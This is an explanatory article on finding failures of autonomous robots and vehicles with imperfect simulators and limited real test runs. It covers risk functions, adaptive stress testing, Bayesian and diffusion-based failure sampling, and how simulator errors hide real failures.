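# Finding failures of autonomous systems with an imperfect simulator and a few real test runs

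## The testing problem and its basic terms

Safety validation means checking whether an autonomous system behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in use. The system may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or an aircraft that finds the runway by camera. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why this is difficult. Many systems contain machine-learned components whose safety properties engineers may not understand well, the surroundings are hard to model, and a mature design may fail so rarely that its failures never show up in ordinary testing.

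A validator can test a machine in real runs or in a simulator. A real run uses the actual machine in actual conditions, and its result is the one that counts, but it takes hardware and staff time, and a failure may damage the machine. A simulator is a program that computes how the machine would move. It can run the same test thousands of times, but its equations or learned networks only approximate the machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats some difference between simulation and the real world as unavoidable, and says it usually consists of many small discrepancies with separate causes. The validator therefore has many simulated results of uncertain relevance and few results from real runs.

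In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to combine simulation with real test runs. They tried it on a robot arm and a small racing car, with limits of 20 and 30 real runs.

### The vocabulary, with a braking car

A car travelling at speed v with constant braking deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), ignoring reaction time. Suppose an obstacle is 30 m ahead when braking begins, so the car fails the test if it needs more than 30 m to stop. The simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the real car achieves only 6 m/s², perhaps because its tyres grip the road less well than the engineers supposed. The validator does not know the real deceleration and can learn about it only by running the car.

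A system's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The car's policy is to brake fully when an obstacle appears. The machine and its policy together make up the system under test. The scenario variable, z, describes the conditions that define one test. Here it is a single number, the speed v. Each run produces a rollout, which is the sequence of states the system passes through from start to finish. The car's rollout is its position and speed at each moment until it stops.

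The validator judges a rollout using a risk function R, which reduces the rollout to one number, and a threshold R_th above which it counts as a failure. For the car, the risk is the stopping distance and the threshold is 30 m. The failure region is the set of all scenarios whose risk exceeds the threshold, which for the car means the speeds from which it cannot stop within 30 m. In a problem with more variables, the region may have an irregular shape or several separate pieces.

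Parashar and colleagues write the simulator as a rule for the next state. At time t the system is in state x_t, its sensors return a measurement y_t, the policy π chooses the action u_t = π(y_t, z), and the next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).

The function f is the model dynamics. (Their full version adds random disturbances to the motion and to the measurements.) The true dynamics, which govern how the real machine moves, have no such formula that the validator could write down. If X_real(z) stands for the real rollout in scenario z, the goal is to find the set

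F_real = { z : R(z, X_real(z)) > R_th }

while observing at most N real rollouts. The number N is the test budget. Nothing in the definition of F_real mentions the simulator, which serves only as an aid to finding the set.

Their first experiment illustrates these symbols. A UR3E robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a fixed target. The policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that learned from recorded expert examples how to choose the next movement. The scenario variable is the block's two starting coordinates, and N is 20. The risk is 1 − γ, where γ is a score between 0 and 1 for the greatest overlap between block and target during the run. A run fails when the risk exceeds 0.3. They justify this threshold by saying that the block then misses the target altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a score that is supposed to measure overlap.

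In the second experiment, an F1-Tenth car, a small autonomous racing platform, follows a winding reference path. Here z consists of the width of the path's curves and the reference speed, and N is 30. The risk is the sum of 20 times the mean tracking error, the maximum error, and 10 times the smallest distance to the goal, and the threshold is 11.5. Parashar and colleagues set these weights by hand after looking at the values each term took in failures. Other defensible weights would give a different failure region for the same car, so the failures found for any system depend on the choice of R and R_th.

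A graded risk gives more information than a verdict of pass or fail. A car that stops after 29 m and one that stops after 10 m both pass, but a graded risk shows that the first nearly failed. This extra information is useful when each real run is expensive. Some systems give only a pass or fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways, and their test returned only whether the network had missed the runway.

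Parashar and colleagues call each real run of the system under test a "demonstration". In robot learning, the word usually means a recording of an expert performing a task so that a robot can imitate it, and their paper also uses it in that sense when describing the data behind the arm's policy. A budget of 20 demonstrations, however, means 20 recorded test runs in which the robot acts under its own policy.

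### Falsification, likely failures and failure probability

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Falsification is the search for a disturbance, or sequence of disturbances, that makes the system violate its safety requirement. The search can stop as soon as it finds one such counterexample. Most-likely failure analysis also requires a probability model p of how often each disturbance occurs in the world, and searches for the failure with the highest likelihood under p. Failure probability estimation uses the same model to estimate how often the system will fail overall.

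For the braking car, falsification would find one speed from which the car needs more than 30 m to stop. To find the most likely failure, the validator also needs to know how often cars brake from each speed, and then picks the most common speed that leads to failure. The failure probability is the share of all braking events in which the car needs more than 30 m to stop.

Parashar and colleagues instead want to find all of F_real, and they call this larger aim "falsification". The survey uses the word in its narrower, more common sense, in which finding a single failing start position for the T-block would be enough. Moss and colleagues list the characterisation of all failure regions as a separate goal, because developers can use it to see where the system is weak.

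The tasks are connected, though. Suppose that the validator knows F_real and has a probability density p(z) for the scenarios that the system will meet. The failure probability is then

P_fail = ∫ p(z) dz, taken over F_real,

the most likely failure is the point of F_real where p(z) is greatest, and any point of F_real will do as a counterexample. The reverse does not hold: a failure probability of 2% gives no hint of which scenarios make up the 2%. Moss and colleagues do obtain all three answers from an estimate of the probability, but they can do so because their method generates a whole distribution of failures on the way to the number.

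A map of F_real without p(z) gives the same weight to a scenario that occurs every day and one that occurs once in a century. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an old study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair many such faults and leave its users hardly any safer. The map is still the right tool for an engineer who wants to fix a robot or keep it out of dangerous conditions, but a regulator who wants to know how often the robot will fail also needs p(z).

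The size of the search also differs between these works. In the survey's general formulation, an adversary may choose a new disturbance at every time step, so the search covers whole sequences of disturbances. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* calls this much more challenging than finding a single disturbance, and Corso and colleagues note that the space of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. In both experiments by Parashar and colleagues, z is two numbers, fixed before the run begins. Without that restriction, 20 or 30 real runs would be very unlikely to be enough to map a failure region.

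### Why finding no failure does not prove safety

A single failure proves that a system can fail, but a record without failures proves much less. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs in software but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception that Dijkstra himself allowed, which is that a program with a finite set of inputs can pass a test on every one of them. Speeds, positions and path widths are continuous, so a validator can't test every scenario, and a small failure region can lie between the tested ones.

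Coverage measures quantify the gaps in testing. Corso and colleagues describe one called dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no tested point. Low dispersion rules out large unexplored areas, but Zhao and colleagues object that a team may reach 100% on some coverage criterion and still have no estimate of how often the vehicle will crash.

A few clean runs can rule out only high failure probabilities. If each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − q)^n. At 95% confidence, n clean runs exclude only the values of q for which this probability is below 5%. Twenty clean runs are consistent with a failure probability of up to 13.9%, and thirty with up to 9.5%. For more than about 30 runs, the upper limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering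 and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 clean runs. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which is far looser here and would require more than 18,000.

Even these limits assume that the validator draws the runs at random from the scenarios the system will meet in service. A validator with 20 runs will be tempted to choose each one for what they might learn from it instead. That may reveal more about where failures occur, but the validator can then no longer estimate the failure rate directly from the results.

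Running the simulator more reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but not the error that comes from a wrong model. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.03%, but only for the simulated system. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) accepts growing evidence that simulated and real performance agree well on average over many tasks, but still concludes that simulation results alone cannot support rigorous statistical claims about the real world. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which locates the failure boundaries of robots in simulated pick-and-place work, claims that those boundaries are valid only in the simulator until someone checks them on hardware.

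Formal verification analyses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists in it. However, it is often impractical for large systems, and the proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches it.

The simulator can be wrong in two ways. A spurious failure is a scenario that fails in simulation but is safe on the real system. It wastes some of the validator's effort or makes the operator more cautious than necessary. A hidden failure is a scenario that is safe in simulation but fails in reality. Zhao and colleagues consider spurious failures tolerable in practice and hidden failures catastrophic. Parashar and colleagues set out to find hidden failures.

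They first search the simulator for scenarios in which the system fails under the unmodified model dynamics. They then repeat the search with random noise added to the simulated motion and measurements, to look for failures that the unmodified model misses. They use the first real runs to test scenarios outside the areas that these two searches marked as risky, because a simulated pass there is weak evidence that the real machine would pass. Finally, they fit a predictor, a statistical model that estimates the risk of any scenario, to the simulated and real results together. They use it to choose the remaining real runs one at a time, refitting it after each run.

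## Failures a simulator can find by itself

The method of Parashar and colleagues begins with the simulator alone. When all random disturbances are switched off, each scenario z has exactly one simulated rollout, X_sim(z). The failure region of this noise-free model is

Z_fail(f) = { z : R(z, X_sim(z)) > R_th }.

Z_fail(f) is defined in the same way as F_real, but with the simulated rollout in place of the real one. In the braking example, the simulator uses a deceleration of 8 m/s², so the predicted stopping distance is v²/16, and Z_fail(f) contains every speed above 21.9 m/s (79 km/h).

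Parashar and colleagues call the members of Z_fail(f) algorithmic failures. Engineers trained the robot arm's policy in simulation and designed the racing car's controller around the simulator's equations. If a policy fails in the model it was designed for, the cause must lie in the policy or the task, not in the model's inaccuracy.

Despite the name, the policy is not always at fault, because some tasks are impossible for any policy. The braking car already brakes as hard as it can, so a better braking rule would not remove any speed from Z_fail(f). In the racing car's simulated runs, a dominant cause of failure was the 0.8-radian limit on the steering angle. Parashar and colleagues do not work out how many of those failures a better controller could have avoided.

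They also make the modest assumption that some members of Z_fail(f) are failures of the real machine, though others may be spurious.

### What the model allows

The ways of searching for Z_fail(f) depend on what kind of model f is. The simplest kind is a short set of equations. The racing car's simulator uses a bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one. In its most basic form, a car with speed v, heading θ, wheelbase L, steering angle δ and acceleration a moves according to

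ṗ_x = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v/L) tan δ, v̇ = a,

where p_x and p_y give its position and a dot means rate of change. A computer evaluates such equations very quickly and can also differentiate them. The result is a gradient, the rate at which the risk changes with each input. At 20 m/s, the braking car's predicted stopping distance grows by 2.5 m for each extra metre per second, so a search for failures should try higher speeds. With hundreds of inputs, a gradient gives the best direction for all of them at once.

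A physics engine is a general program for computing how solid bodies move and collide. The T-block experiment uses PyMunk, a two-dimensional engine. Contact makes gradients unreliable because a tiny change in the pusher's path can determine whether it turns the block by catching a corner or misses and leaves it in place. Parashar and colleagues describe their PyMunk model as non-differentiable. Some engines do supply gradients, but Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, point out that rigid contact violates the smoothness condition behind their convergence guarantee. Detailed simulators can also be slow. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of a commercial truck's driving software, or about 47 seconds per run. A validator who also has a faster,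 cruder simulator can divide the work between the two, an approach called multi-fidelity search.

Other models take their numbers from recorded data. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues simulated encounters between aircraft. They used equations for the aircraft's motion, but took the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of United States airspace. Such a model can assign a probability to each manoeuvre, which is necessary when searching for likely failures.

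A learned neural simulator replaces the equations with a neural network trained on recorded motion to predict the next state. Such a network has gradients, and a graphics processor can run many copies of it in parallel. Its predictions are least reliable where it has little training data, so a network trained on few falls may predict that a stumbling robot stays upright.

Some simulators are black boxes, meaning the validator can supply inputs and read outputs but has no access to gradients or internal state. Search methods differ in how much access to the simulator they need. As Corso and colleagues explain, general-purpose optimisation needs only a safety score for each complete run. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, can often work with a simulator that can only reset and step forward. Path-planning methods build a failure from partial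 trajectories, and most need to return the simulator to an earlier state.

### Grids and random sampling

Parashar and colleagues searched both of their simulators with a grid of 900 evenly spaced scenarios and recorded which ones failed. A square grid of that size has 30 values of each variable. For the racing car, neighbouring points were about 0.2 apart in speed, which ranged from 0.5 to 6.5. A grid returns many failures together with the safe scenarios around them, so it approximates the whole of Z_fail(f) and can miss only regions small enough to fit between its points.

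Each additional variable multiplies the number of runs by 30. Three variables need 27,000 runs, which a fast simulator can manage. Twenty need 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which would take about 10¹⁶ years at a million runs per second. A coarser grid does not help much, because even two values per variable require just over a million runs and leave everything between those values untested.

Random sampling has no fixed spacing, and the number of runs it needs depends on the share of scenarios that fail. That share can shrink quickly as variables are added. If a system fails only when every variable is in the upper half of its range, a quarter of all scenarios fail with two variables, but fewer than one in a million fail with twenty. Parashar and colleagues recommend simple random testing for two or three variables and more elaborate sampling for larger problems.

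Searching over whole sequences of disturbances, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind, takes many more than twenty variables. Once the sequence is fixed, the simulated run is repeatable, so the sequence can be treated as one long scenario variable. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) studied a car crossing an intersection with four sensor errors at each of 23 moments, so each sequence consisted of 92 numbers.

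The first method was Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances at random according to their assumed probabilities p. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or about one in 688,000. These runs and those for three easier cases took three weeks on a computer cluster. Collisions found this way are a fair sample of all collisions under p, with likelier ones appearing more often, so researchers use long Monte Carlo runs to check faster methods.

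### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing saves runs by using the results of earlier ones to choose the next. It trains an adversary, a program that picks the disturbance at each time step and tries to make the system fail. The reward that Lee and colleagues give the adversary has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x_t | s_t), where p(x_t | s_t) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance x_t in the current state s_t.
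- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus R_E.
- If the run ends without failure, it loses d, the distance by which the system escaped failure.

In early runs, the penalty d guides the search towards failure because it is smaller for near misses than for comfortable escapes. Once the adversary can cause failures, the sum of the log densities guides it towards likelier ones, because that sum is the logarithm of the densities' product. Two disturbances with densities 0.1 and 0.1 (product 0.01) therefore receive a higher total reward than two with densities 0.5 and 0.01 (product 0.005). R_E must be much larger than −d, or the adversary may prefer a likely run that ends safely.

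Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They had received it as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

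Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first warning, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

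For each starting situation, the method returns only the most likely failure it has found. Warner and colleagues show the effect of this on a commercial product, the driving software of a truck. They tested it in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead, and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Most of these collisions followed a similar pattern, a weakness called mode collapse, although a cluster analysis divided them into three groups.

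Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be brittle to train, and the truck results support this. The adversary caused collisions in 96% of its training runs with a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% with a rate of 0.001. A validator who had tried only the higher rate might have judged the truck much harder to crash. Training can also take a long time when each simulation run is slow, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a remedy, the backward algorithm, which starts from failures already found in a faster simulator.

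### Bayesian inference over failure trajectories

A developer who repairs the likeliest failure may leave a different and almost equally likely one in place. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, therefore aimed at the whole distribution of failures. If x is a sequence of disturbances, the target is

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P_fail if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

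This is Bayesian inference, with p(x) as the belief about the disturbances before the run and p(x | failure) as the belief after learning that the run failed. The sampling algorithm needs only ratios of these probabilities, so P_fail can remain unknown.

The difficulty is that the target is zero for every safe run. A search that starts from a safe run has no slope to follow. Delecki and colleagues replace the sharp boundary with a smooth penalty based on Δ, the distance between a safe run and failure:

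score(x) = log p(x) − Δ²/(2ε) + constant.

A larger ε makes the penalty's slope gentler but follows the true boundary less closely. With ε = 0.01, the penalty is 12.5 for a run at distance 0.5 and about 3.1 for a run at distance 0.25.

The sampling algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then works much like a ball rolling over a landscape in which likely failures are the valleys. It starts from one sequence of disturbances and gives it a random push. It follows the gradient of the score for a while, running the simulator along the way, and accepts or rejects the sequence it reaches. The acceptance rule is designed so that, over a long run, the accepted sequences follow the smoothed target. Because a single chain can stay in one valley, Delecki and colleagues start 10 to 30 chains from different places.

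In their three tests, between 16% and 98% of the sampled runs were failures, against 0.3% or fewer with Monte Carlo:

| Simulated system | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced by a neural network | 98% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.003% |

They also report finding failures 5 to 10 times faster in computing time, but their figures for the lander show a speedup of only about 2.4 times. Some of the pedestrian failures are of doubtful value because the car has already stopped when the pedestrian walks into it. The simulator counts any contact as a collision, so a validator still has to read through the failures and decide which matter.

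Dawson and Fan use a similar idea without a sharp line between success and failure. They sample scenarios in proportion to p(z) · e^{J(z)}, where J is a cost that takes the place of the risk function. Raising a scenario's cost by 1 increases its weight as much as making it e (about 2.7) times as likely. This produces many scenarios that are both high-cost and plausible, and the method then adjusts the system's design to handle them.

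To check the predictions, Dawson and Fan ran each finished design on 100,000 random scenarios. In a drone formation and a power grid, a rival method that searched by gradient descent predicted that its new design handled all the failures the method had found, but the design had a long tail of bad outcomes in the random scenarios. Gradient descent moves each candidate to a nearby peak in the cost and stops there. Sampling takes random steps, so a candidate can leave one peak and find another.

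Their method also works without gradients, so they could measure what gradients add. On several problems, sampling with gradients needed less than half as many iterations, but computing the gradients typically made the program two to three times slower. With that slowdown, gradients save little computing time unless they reduce the number of iterations by well over a factor of two. Dawson and Fan found that gradients helped more on problems with more variables.

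### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Many simulators have no gradients, and failures in them may still take several different forms. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this case that treats the simulator as a black box. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. The model generates disturbances that cause failures, while the T-block arm's policy, also a diffusion model, generates movements.

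At the outset there are few or no failures to train it on. The method gets round this by raising its standard gradually. It measures each run by its robustness, the margin by which the system avoided failure, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of disturbance sequences from p, simulate them and train the diffusion model on the results.
2. Rank the batch by robustness and set a cutoff that keeps the worst 30% or 50%.
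3. Ask the model for new sequences with robustness somewhere between the cutoff and outright failure.
4. Simulate these sequences, add them to the earlier ones and lower the cutoff by ranking the new batch.
5. Retrain the model on every sequence so far that falls below the cutoff, and repeat from step 3 until the cutoff reaches the failure level.

The trained model can then produce as many candidate failures as the validator wants, and their distribution approximates the distribution of failures. The approximation needs checking because the algorithm uses p directly only for the first batch and does not reweight later samples to match p.

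Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. They disturbed six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, a total of 1,200 variables. Ten million Monte Carlo runs, equivalent to 4.7 days on one processor core, gave a failure probability of about 1 in 9,000 and supplied 1,000 true failures for comparison. They then trained the diffusion model, adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method with the same number of simulations each. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple bell-shaped distribution to the worst runs. Coverage here is the share of true failures with at least one generated run close by.

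| Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

The last row is not quite fair to adaptive stress testing, which looks for a single likely failure and does not try to cover the others. But coverage is what matters to a validator who wants the whole failure region. Wang and colleagues later extended the diffusion method from one fixed starting state to any starting state at their intersection. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor for traffic from the south.

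On the commercial truck, diffusion-based sampling had a much lower yield. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, at a computing cost of about 52 cents each, against 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. However, Warner and colleagues found that its collisions were more varied and, under the assumed sensor errors, far more likely, even though the reward in adaptive stress testing is meant to favour likely failures. They also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. In four, it would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s², and they attribute the other five to the planning software. The same check would show which of the algorithmic failures reported by Parashar and colleagues a better policy could prevent.

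### The shared premise

All these searches treat the simulator's result for a scenario as the real one. Adaptive stress testing computes its reward from simulated runs, Bayesian inference follows the slope of the simulated risk, and the diffusion model trains on runs that came close to failure in simulation. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method can therefore predict only failures that the simulator models. In the braking example, the simulator predicts that a car travelling at 20 m/s will stop after 25 m, 5 m short of the obstacle. The real car needs 33 m and hits the obstacle, but no search of that simulator, however thorough, would list 20 m/s as a failure.

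## Failures hidden by the difference between model and reality

Whether a simulator hides a failure, as it does for the car at 20 m/s, depends on two quantities: how far the simulated run stays below the threshold, and how much the simulator underestimates the risk. Let R_sim(z) be the risk computed from the simulated rollout and R_real(z) the risk computed from the real one. The model error in scenario z is

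e(z) = R_real(z) − R_sim(z).

A scenario is a hidden failure when

R_sim(z) ≤ R_th but R_sim(z) + e(z) > R_th,

and a spurious failure when

R_sim(z) > R_th but R_sim(z) + e(z) ≤ R_th.

A simulator error changes a test's result only if it moves the predicted risk across the failure threshold. For example, if an obstacle is 30 m ahead and the simulator predicts that the car will stop after 10 m, underestimating the stopping distance by 8 m is harmless. If it predicts 29.5 m, underestimating by 1 m hides a collision.

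In the braking example, the simulated stopping distance is v²/16 and the real one is v²/12, so the error, v²/48, grows with speed. The simulated car passes at speeds up to 21.9 m/s, but the real car passes only up to 19.0 m/s (68 km/h). Failures between these two speeds are hidden because the simulated car passes there, so the validator cannot find them by sampling the simulator more densely.

An error in the opposite direction produces spurious failures. If the simulator had assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 8, its limit would be 17.3 m/s, and the failures it found between 17.3 and 19.0 m/s would not occur in reality.

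A simulator can produce hidden failures in some scenarios and spurious failures in others, and the two can cancel out in an average. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in a policy's average score. Suppose 5 scenarios in 100 are hidden failures and another 5 are spurious. The failure rate is the same in simulation and reality, so the performance gap in that rate is zero, even though the simulator is wrong in ten scenarios.

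The definitions assume that a scenario always gives the same result on the real machine, but the same scenario may fail on one run and pass on the next. "Hidden" therefore has to describe either a single run or a scenario whose probability of failure exceeds some agreed level.

### The remainder Z_real

Parashar and colleagues express the relation between simulated and real failures as

F_real ⊆ Z_fail(f) ∪ Z_real.

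Z_real is the set of failures caused by model mismatch, disturbances or unknown factors. They present this formula as a consequence of their assumption that the simulator and the real machine share some failures, but it holds without that assumption. Any real failure outside Z_fail(f) belongs to Z_real by definition, so the formula is true of every simulator, however bad. If the braking simulator assumed a deceleration of 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, Z_fail(f) would begin at 77 m/s (279 km/h). The formula would still hold, with every speed from 19.0 to 77 m/s in Z_real.

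The smallest possible Z_real is the set of hidden failures. The formula does not give the size or location of this set, so a validator can conclude from it only that a search of the simulator may miss some failures.

A limit on the model error would give the validator something to work with. Suppose that, wherever the simulator predicts a pass, the real risk exceeds the simulated risk by at most E. Then

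F_real ⊆ { z : R_sim(z) > R_th − E }.

For the braking car, E is 10 m, the value of v²/48 at 21.9 m/s. A validator who knew this would lower the threshold from 30 m to 20 m and treat every speed above 17.9 m/s as a possible failure. This larger region contains all the hidden failures, but it also includes the safe speeds from 17.9 to 19.0 m/s. But the validator does not know E, which can be far larger than the errors that engineers usually measure.

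### How small errors grow

A simulator computes a run one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. An error in one step therefore affects all later steps.

A short derivation gives a limit on the accumulated error. Let g(x) be the model's next state when the system is in state x and follows its policy, and let g_real(x) be the real machine's next state. Assume two things:

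- From the same state, the two predictions differ by at most d, so |g_real(x) − g(x)| ≤ d. This is the one-step error.
- If two simulated runs are a distance r apart, they are at most L·r apart one step later. L is the closed-loop growth factor, and "closed-loop" means that it includes the policy's corrections.

Let Δ_t be the distance between the real and simulated states after t steps, starting from Δ_0 = 0. In each step, the existing distance grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most d:

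Δ_{t+1} ≤ L·Δ_t + d.

The limit is therefore d after one step, d(1 + L) after two and d(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives

Δ_T ≤ d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) when L ≠ 1, and Δ_T ≤ d·T when L = 1.

With a one-step error of 0.01, in whatever unit measures the state, the limits are:

| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
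| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 |

After 10 steps the three cases are hard to tell apart, but after 100 steps the largest limit is about 130 times the smallest. When L is below 1, the limit never exceeds d/(1 − L), which is 0.2 here, however long the run is.

These figures are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel because they point in different directions. But a validator who wants a guaranteed E must use the worst case. If the risk changes by at most K for each unit of error in the state, then E is at most K times the largest error in the run. A limit of 26 m would be useless to someone whose threshold is a stopping distance of 30 m.

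L can also change during a run. A good controller keeps L below 1 by pulling the machine back towards its intended path, but it may lose that ability near a failure. A walking robot recovers from a small push, but when it is close to tipping over, a slight difference in posture can decide whether it falls. The simulator is then least dependable near failures, which are the scenarios that matter most to the validator.

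The one-step limit d must hold in every state that the real machine reaches, and a low average error does not guarantee this. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a learned model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy visits repeatedly. They also note that a model can reproduce one policy's runs without being right about states the policy seldom visits. So a simulator that matches a hundred recordings of normal driving may still be wrong about a skid.

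*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how errors grow in neural simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators follow a published design called the Robotic World Model. A network reads the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts its next state, 50 times per simulated second. Singh started two copies of each simulator from almost identical conditions, gave them the same joint commands and measured how fast they drifted apart.

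The result depended on how far ahead the network had learned to predict. In networks trained to predict a single step, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or a factor of about 1.012 per step. In networks trained on eight steps of their own predictions, it shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, or a factor of about 0.991 per step. The commands were fixed in advance, so these rates leave out the corrections that a policy would make.

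The networks trained on single steps had 14% less error than the others over one step. But they had 2.6 times as much error after 100 steps, or two seconds, and 5.4 times as much after 368 steps. An engineer who had compared the simulators one step ahead would have picked the worse one for predicting whole runs.

Shrinking gaps do not prove that a simulator is accurate, though, because two copies of it can converge on the same wrong answer. In Singh's main group, 17 simulators predicted the robot's state after 100 steps less accurately than a guess that it would not change. In 15 of those 17, small differences stayed the same or shrank. The formula allows for this because when L is below 1, the error can still settle at d/(1 − L), which is large if d is large.

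### Where the errors come from

Errors with different causes need different remedies, and some causes give less warning than others.

Wrong parameters are the simplest cause. The braking simulator uses the right equation with the wrong deceleration. Measuring a few real stops would correct the value and leave no failures hidden. In practice, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* explains, properties such as friction are hard to measure exactly and can change over time, so the corrected value may later be wrong.

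Omitted physics is harder to repair because the equation lacks a term. Most simulators treat a robot's links as rigid and its joints as ideal, but real links bend and real joints have play. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, so a motor may deliver less torque during hard acceleration. The racing car's simulator leaves out sideways tyre slip at high speed.

Adjusting a simulator's parameters to match a test can hide an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s², but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and the simulator ignores the delay. From 10 m/s the car stops in 9.25 m, 3 m of which it covers during the delay. An engineer who fits the simulator to this stop will conclude that the deceleration is 5.4 m/s². The simulator then reproduces the measured stop, but it overestimates the stopping distance from 20 m/s, predicting 37 m when the car needs only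 31 m. If the engineer had fitted it to a stop from 30 m/s instead, it would have underestimated the distance at low speed, predicting 7.25 m from 10 m/s when the car needs 9.25 m.

Omitted limits are boundaries that constrain the real machine but are missing from the simulator. Motor drivers cut off the current above a fixed level, and engineers often program "virtual walls" that stop a robot from moving into certain areas. The simulator for the T-block experiment has no model of the robot arm, so it ignores the limits of the arm's workspace. A limit has no effect on the motion until the machine reaches it, so simulated and real runs can agree closely in every scenario tested so far and then diverge abruptly in the next.

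Inaccurate sensor simulation can also hide failures, even when the simulated motion is right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes real sensor noise as dependent on the surroundings and correlated over time, whereas many simulators add simple Gaussian noise of a fixed strength. Correlation matters because a system can usually survive one bad reading but may not survive many in a row. Suppose a detector takes ten pictures per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second is one in ten billion. If glare causes the misses, one miss makes the next far more likely, and a full second without a detection may be common.

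A learned simulator has a further weakness, because the recordings that it learned from may contain no failures at all.

### A learned simulator trained without falls

Singh's audit gives an example of this weakness. Robotic World Model released a recording of ANYmal D with 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, in which the robot never falls. The perfectly clean resets between the recording's ten episodes show that it comes from a simulator.

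Singh trained new simulators on this recording and then trained walking policies inside them by reinforcement learning. Each simulator includes a separate network that predicts when an episode ends, for example because the robot has fallen. The recording contained no falls, so this network had no positive examples to learn from.

Inside these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. Singh also built a model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and the same policies fell there in all 80 episodes. The audit therefore shows that a learned simulator can hide failures that a physics engine predicts. It used no hardware, so it doesn't show how often the real ANYmal would have fallen. The engine probably didn't cause the falls, since the walking policy released with the Robotic World Model fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes.

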